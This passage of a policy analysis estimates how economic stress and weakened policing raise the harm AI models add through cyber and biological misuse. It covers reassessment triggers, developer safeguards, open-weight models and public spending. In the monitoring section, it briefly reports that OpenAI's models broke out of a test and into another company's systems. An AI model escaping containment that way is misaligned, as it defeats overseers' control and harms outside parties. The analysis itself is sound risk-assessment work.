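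There are only five actors here, so a 4.3% increase would add about a fifth of a person. A sixth actor would add $100 million a year to the expected harm, and a crime rate is almost no help in predicting whether one will appear. That person might be a Soviet-style weapons scientist who has gone unpaid for months, or a prosperous believer like those who joined Aum Shinrikyo.

AI could raise the risk even without a recession. If 50 other people wanted to cause harm but lacked the skill, and a model gave each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the risk would double.

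Governments could go decades without noticing that AI had raised the risk of an attack. If the yearly chance of an attack were 0.5%, 20 years in a row without one would be 90% likely. If AI had tripled the chance to 1.5%, 20 years without an attack would still be 74% likely.

Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological attacks was too thin to support a numerical estimate. They divided an attack into steps and found that some depend on information, which language models can help with, while others depend on materials and practical skill. If the practical steps together succeed only 1% of the time, even perfect information cannot raise the overall chance of success above 1%. They also warned against counting a step as a single obstacle when there are several ways past it, because that makes the attack look harder than it is.

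Common crimes can also, in rare cases, be disastrous. In the stable year, 199 of the 200 successful attacks might do $100,000 of damage each, while one hits a payment network and does $80.1 million. The average is still $500,000, but a single attack causes four-fifths of the harm. Experts who picture a typical attack will tend to leave that one out. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the total in such cases and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

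A separate model would start with the few actors who could carry out the attack and estimate how stress would affect each of them. They might lose their income, find dangerous material unguarded or face a slower emergency response. The result should include the chance of exceeding a stated level of harm, such as 1,000 deaths within ten years, because an average would hide it. An assessor should also keep this result separate from the total for common crimes. Most of the cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues estimate comes from many small attacks, so combining the two could hide even a sharp change in the risk of a disaster.

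### Common errors

| Error | Sign of it | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Double counting | Two terms rise for the same reason | Risk too high |
| Applying group averages to individuals | Every laid-off person gets the same increase | Many false suspects |
| Treating poverty as intent | The number of would-be killers follows the unemployment rate | Too much weight on the poor, too little on ideology |
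| Carrying offline estimates online | Burglary or robbery figures appear unchanged in a fraud model | Either direction |
| Ignoring time lags | Every multiplier starts on the day of the layoffs | Too high at first, or too low later |

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make with the multiplier for actors, because its high value, 1.3, already includes some extra attempts. Using 1.3 in the stress test while also raising attempts by 20% gives $254 million, compared with $211 million if attempts are left unchanged.

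Group averages are misleading because the increase is concentrated in a few people. Only about 200 in 100,000 laid-off Brazilian men would be prosecuted for an economic crime in a year, so a bank or police force that treated them all as suspects would be wrong about 99,800 of them. The increase may also vary within the group. If the young and recently hired workers behind the Brazilian result made up half the group, their increase would be about 86% and everyone else's would be zero.

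An assessor can avoid treating poverty as intent by stating the motive before choosing a multiplier. If the motive is not money, a multiplier from research on job loss and crime does not apply.

Offline crime figures can be misleading even when the crime is for profit. In Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio's *Supplement to "The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil"* (2022), drug trafficking, theft and robbery make up 25.9% of all prosecutions, and fraud only 3.7%. Fraud is therefore about a tenth of the economically motivated crime behind the 43% figure, and its response to job loss could be quite different. This error would have little effect on the stress test, because removing the increase in actors only lowers the total from $203 million to $195 million. It would matter more in scenario B, where services are intact and new offenders account for more of the change.

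Time lags can lead an assessor to underestimate or overestimate harm. Suppose unemployment benefits prevent any increase in the first year, the extra offenders appear in the second, and the service cuts take effect in the third. Harm without AI would be $100 million in the first year, $104 million in the second and $203 million in the third, for a total of about $408 million. An assessor who checked only the first year would predict $300 million over the three years, and one who applied every multiplier from the start would predict $610 million. An AI model that triples risk would add about $815 million, half of it in the third year.

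## Using the result: model release, safeguards, income support and policing

In the three-year example, half of the harm the AI model adds comes in the third year, long after its release. An assessment made only at release would miss this change, so the timing of required reassessments matters.

### When current rules require a new assessment

None of the main update rules names unemployment, police cuts or fiscal stress as a reason to reassess, though some leave room for them.

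Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must give regulators a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe the explanation no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a change to the model. For their most capable models, they must also submit a new report every six months, but they can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, even if unemployment has doubled.

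But the EU rules also require developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their explanation would fail, and to update the report if one of them occurs. The Code treats the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors as a source of risk, along with a vulnerable social environment. A developer could therefore list the closure of a national cybercrime unit, and the existing rules would require it to update the report if that happened.

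The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST, more directly recommends that developers update their estimates if changes in the "broader ecosystem" make society more or less vulnerable to harm. A recession or a cut in policing would fit that description, but the draft gives no examples and doesn't indicate how large a change should count.

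Companies' own policies depend more on capability. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it has a significantly more capable or riskier model. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so a rise in ordinary fraud would fall outside it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. The ransomware attacks in SaferAI's example cost about $0.8 million each, so even a thousand extra attacks, costing about $800 million in total, might not qualify. OpenAI does record the conditions under which its safety justification may fail. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and updates it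 when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

OpenAI (2026) says its approach to the most serious risks is based on an older document, the Preparedness Framework. Like Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, it relies on capability thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model meets that threshold because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

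### Triggers for each scenario

The indicators used earlier to tell the four scenarios apart are too slow to serve as triggers, because much of the damage may have been done by the time police numbers have fallen by 10%.

| Scenario | Reassess when | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A. Recession, capable state | Unemployment rises 1.5 points in six months, or the government launches emergency benefits | Forged documents and false benefit claims |
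| B. Lasting displacement | More than 5% of programmers and security staff lose their jobs in a year, or many displaced workers are within three months of losing benefits | Number and skill of attackers |
| C. Displacement and cuts | A cybercrime or warning unit closes or loses a fifth of its staff | Attempts and chance of success |
| D. Already fragile state | Police, soldiers or database staff go two months without pay, or an armed group seizes an armoury or laboratory | Stolen data and weapons, misuse by officials |

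These thresholds are judgements, so an assessor could test them on the past 20 years of data and make any trigger less sensitive if it would have prompted a review almost every year. In the US, the trigger for C would already have been met by August 2026, when CISA had lost almost a third of its staff. The unemployment trigger for A would not have been met, because unemployment was 4.0% in November.

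A trigger should start a review without automatically changing who can use the model. The assessor then works out whether the model's added harm is still within the developer's limit. In the worked example, the model adds $200 million of harm in a stable year and the developer accepts up to $250 million, so the added harm can rise by 25% before it exceeds the limit. The best guess for scenario C was a 29% rise, to $258 million, which is slightly over the limit.

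The developer could avoid this by leaving a larger safety margin at release. To stay under $250 million in 95% of the simulated outcomes for scenario C, the model could add no more than about $152 million in a stable year. If the four terms rise and fall together, the figure drops to about $128 million. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends larger margins for risks that are more severe or less certain. The EU rules require margins that allow for changes in the sources of risk, which arguably already include the number and motivation of attackers.

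### What developers can do

A developer that has gone over its limit has several options, and they affect different terms of the calculation.

| Option | Term it lowers | Main weakness under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access, with vetted users first | Actors who can use the model; chance of success, if defenders fix flaws first | Works only until similar models are free to download |
| Identity checks | Actors; attempts by people the developer has banned | More people may rent out their identities |
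| Stronger monitoring | Attempts; chance of success, if the developer warns victims | Cannot cover models on private computers |
| Local threat intelligence | None directly, but it helps aim the other measures | Needs staff who know the language and local crime |
| Larger safety margin | None, but it leaves room for error | Delays useful releases |

None of these options does much about damage once an attack has succeeded.

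Hardship can also weaken identity checks. North Korean programmers who work for US companies rely on Americans to keep their work laptops, and someone who needs money could similarly pass an AI company's identity check and rent out the account. A developer that responds to mass layoffs by requiring identity documents should also look for accounts where the language, working hours or location suddenly changes.

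Monitoring is one of the few options with a published figure for its overhead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI introduced this monitoring after its own models broke out of a test and into another company's systems, so the overhead of monitoring for human misuse may differ.

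Suppose the developer in the worked example spends $500 million a year running its model. Monitoring every request at a 20% overhead would cost $100 million, but the developer needs to prevent only $58 million of harm to bring the added harm in scenario C back to $200 million. If it used cheap automated scans to pick out the riskiest tenth of requests and closely monitored only those, the close monitoring would cost about $10 million. This would be worthwhile if most of the misuse is in that tenth, which the developer could check by reviewing a random sample of the rest.

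### How open-weight models limit these options

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's checks. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

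Economic stress lasts much longer than that. In the stress test, the model added about $407 million a year, so safeguards that blocked half of this would save about $610 million over three years. If an equally capable open-weight model came out after six months and every attacker switched to it, the safeguards would save only about $102 million.

Not every attacker would switch to open-weight models. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argued in comments on the first NIST draft that sophisticated attackers can use these models, but that developers' detection tools would still catch people with fewer resources. If half of the harm still went through the closed model, the safeguards would save about $356 million. Many people drawn in by job loss would be beginners, so this matters more under economic stress than in a normal year, at least until criminals sell open-weight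 models in a form beginners can use.

Six months is also enough time to patch a lot of software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage and should get advanced AI before offensive capabilities become widely available. Police cuts and layoffs make that advantage harder to use. For example, a hospital with no IT staff cannot install the patches. A developer using staged access during a crisis should therefore consider offering help with installation as well as access to the model.

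A developer that publishes its model's weights can't withdraw them if the economy collapses a year later, so it should assess the model against the worst conditions that are reasonably likely while people are using it. A developer in a country now in scenario B should probably assume scenario C.

The lag also complicates the meaning of marginal risk. Anthropic uses the term when arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. By that measure, a model's marginal risk falls as free alternatives improve, even if total harm from AI is rising, so every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk during a crisis. A government needs to compare the harm with all of these systems to the harm with none of them.

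### What governments can do

Public measures can lower the baseline itself, which developers' safeguards cannot, and they work even if the attacker uses a downloaded model.

In scenario B, income support would have to last as long as the displacement. The permanent US programme for extending unemployment benefits starts only when a state's unemployment is high, so it could miss office workers who spend two years looking for work while overall unemployment stays near 4%. A government could instead base the length of benefits on how long people from each occupation take to find work. It could also reduce payments gradually, since crime jumped in Brazil and Denmark when benefits stopped. Spreading the same money over more months might avoid some of that jump, though this is an inference that neither study tested.

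As a defence against misuse alone, however, income support is expensive. The table compares three ways to spend $5 million in a year.

| Spending | What $5 million buys | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware warning unit | 20 staff at $250,000 each, including equipment | $18 million less damage |
| Patrol officers | 38 officers | $8 million less harm to crime victims |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Six more months for about 500 workers | 0.15 fewer people prosecuted for economic crime |

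The first row assumes that the unit sends about 2,100 warnings, as CISA did in 2024, and that one in ten leads the victim to remove the intruder. By SaferAI's figures, about 11% of those 210 intruders would otherwise have completed the attack, so the unit prevents about 22 successful attacks at roughly $0.8 million each. The row also assumes generous staffing, since a single employee sent all of CISA's warnings. The second row uses Chalfin and McCrary's averages for what an officer costs and saves. The third row combines a typical US payment of $380 a week with the Brazilian crime figures, and assumes that benefits fully offset the effect of job loss.

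To prevent as much harm as the warning unit, benefits would have to prevent about $120 million of harm for each person they kept out of court. Even if police caught only one offender in a hundred, so that each person kept out of court stood for a hundred offenders, that would be about $1.2 million per offender. Most of the money goes to people who would have obeyed the law anyway, so a government should not count on benefits to replace a cybercrime unit. The reason to provide benefits is that they pay for people's rent and food.

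These are average returns, so a second warning unit would probably prevent less than the first. But the comparison supports protecting small specialist teams when a government cuts police budgets. The government could give them a separate budget line, publish their staff numbers, and make sure at least two people know each important contact.

Paid work makes more sense when a government can identify the few people with dangerous skills. In the earlier example of a rare attack, each capable attacker added $100 million a year to expected harm. Paying specialists $100,000 a year would break even if it kept one in a thousand from becoming such an attacker. The grants to Soviet scientists kept people in research, but nobody knows how many would otherwise have sold their knowledge. The share could be below one in a thousand, so the case is strongest for a short list of people with directly relevant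 experience. A bonus for staying might also help, since the former fighters in Liberia who were waiting for a payment reported the largest drop in recruitment activity.

Governments could hire laid-off programmers and security staff to update software at hospitals, water utilities and small towns. This could make attacks less likely to succeed and reduce the number of people looking for criminal work.

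Backups for essential services are the main way to lower damage. They include offline copies of records, practice working on paper, and a second way to collect taxes, such as the bank payments that Costa Rica used. In scenario C, backups that kept damage per attack at its normal level would lower expected harm without AI from $129 million to about $117 million. With a model that triples harm, they would prevent about $35 million in harm a year. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends this kind of resilience, but warns that it should not become an excuse for failing to prevent harm earlier.

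### Whether capability makes social conditions irrelevant

One could object that economic desperation and state fragility change the risk too little to matter. In the worked example, scenario C raised the marginal risk by only 29% at the best guess, and the uplift ratio affected it far more. Models are also improving quickly, and one that can break into well-protected networks on its own may change cybercrime more in a month than a recession would in three years.

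In scenario A or B, most developers will rarely need to change a release because of the economy. But economic stress multiplies the harm that models add, so if better models add ten times as much harm, a 29% increase in the baseline also leads to ten times as much extra harm. Checking a few public statistics every quarter takes very little effort by comparison.

Developers could test the objection with their own records. US states pay unemployment benefits for different lengths of time, so people laid off in the same month lose their benefits at different times. A developer could take random samples of accounts from each state, review them under the same rules, and see whether misuse of the same model rises soon after benefits end. If it does, social conditions matter even when capability is fixed. If there is no such rise across several well-measured rounds of layoffs, assessors should set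 the multiplier for actors to 1 and stop spending time on it.

The test would miss people who use stolen accounts or downloaded models, and it would not cover police cuts. A better way to study those cuts would be to compare the change in attack rates after a specialist police unit closes with the change over the same period in similar countries where such a unit stayed open.

### Whether restrictions would harm poorer countries

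A developer that sees a high multiplier for scenario D might block the country, which would hurt many people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital in a fragile state has few security staff and may need AI more than a hospital in Denmark. Local firms would also lose a tool that their foreign competitors can use, which could worsen the unemployment that caused the concern.

Blocking fragile countries would probably not stop many attackers. They can hide their location, buy stolen accounts or download a model, while an honest clinic is less likely to do any of these. Organised gangs also tend to prefer working states to collapsed ones, so a list of the most fragile countries would miss many of them. Even identity checks that apply equally everywhere can exclude poorer users, since the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity.

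Developers still have reason to set some limits. If a government has lost control of its police databases, or its officials are using AI to find opponents, selling it a more capable system could do serious harm. The developer can limit that government's access without cutting off the country's residents. For dangerous capabilities such as finding unknown software flaws, it can vet users the same way in every country and accept a reference from a hospital, university or employer if an applicant has no identity card.

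Evidence from a temporary block could help settle the disagreement. If attacks traced to the country fell sharply while hospitals and firms found other tools, regional limits would look more reasonable. If lawful use collapsed and attacks continued, the developer should end the block and spend the money on local threat intelligence instead.

### Whether fear of unemployed people would justify surveillance

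Research linking job loss to crime could encourage governments to watch people who claim benefits, or AI companies to watch users who mention being laid off. This would be a mistake, because even an accurate screening system would flag mostly innocent people. In the Brazilian example, about 200 of 100,000 laid-off men would be prosecuted for an economic crime in a year. Suppose a system flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag 180 offenders and 998 innocent people, so about 85% of those flagged would be innocent.

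Surveillance could also increase the risk it was meant to reduce. If people believed that claiming benefits put them on a police list, some would not claim and would have less money and more reason to steal. People might also stop asking an AI system for help with debt or job applications.

An assessor needs only totals, such as the number of people losing benefits in a region, to adjust the multipliers. Governments could let the statistics office publish those totals but forbid it to share individual records with police or AI companies. Developers should monitor what people try to do with the model, such as writing ransomware, and ignore whether they have a job. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests scanning with automated tools first and then having people check the results, partly to improve privacy.

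The best argument for using employment records is that behaviour alone may reveal an attack too late. Supporters would have to show, on past cases, that adding employment status to a behaviour-based system catches many more attackers with few extra false alarms. The improvement would also have to hold up when tested on new people and in another region.
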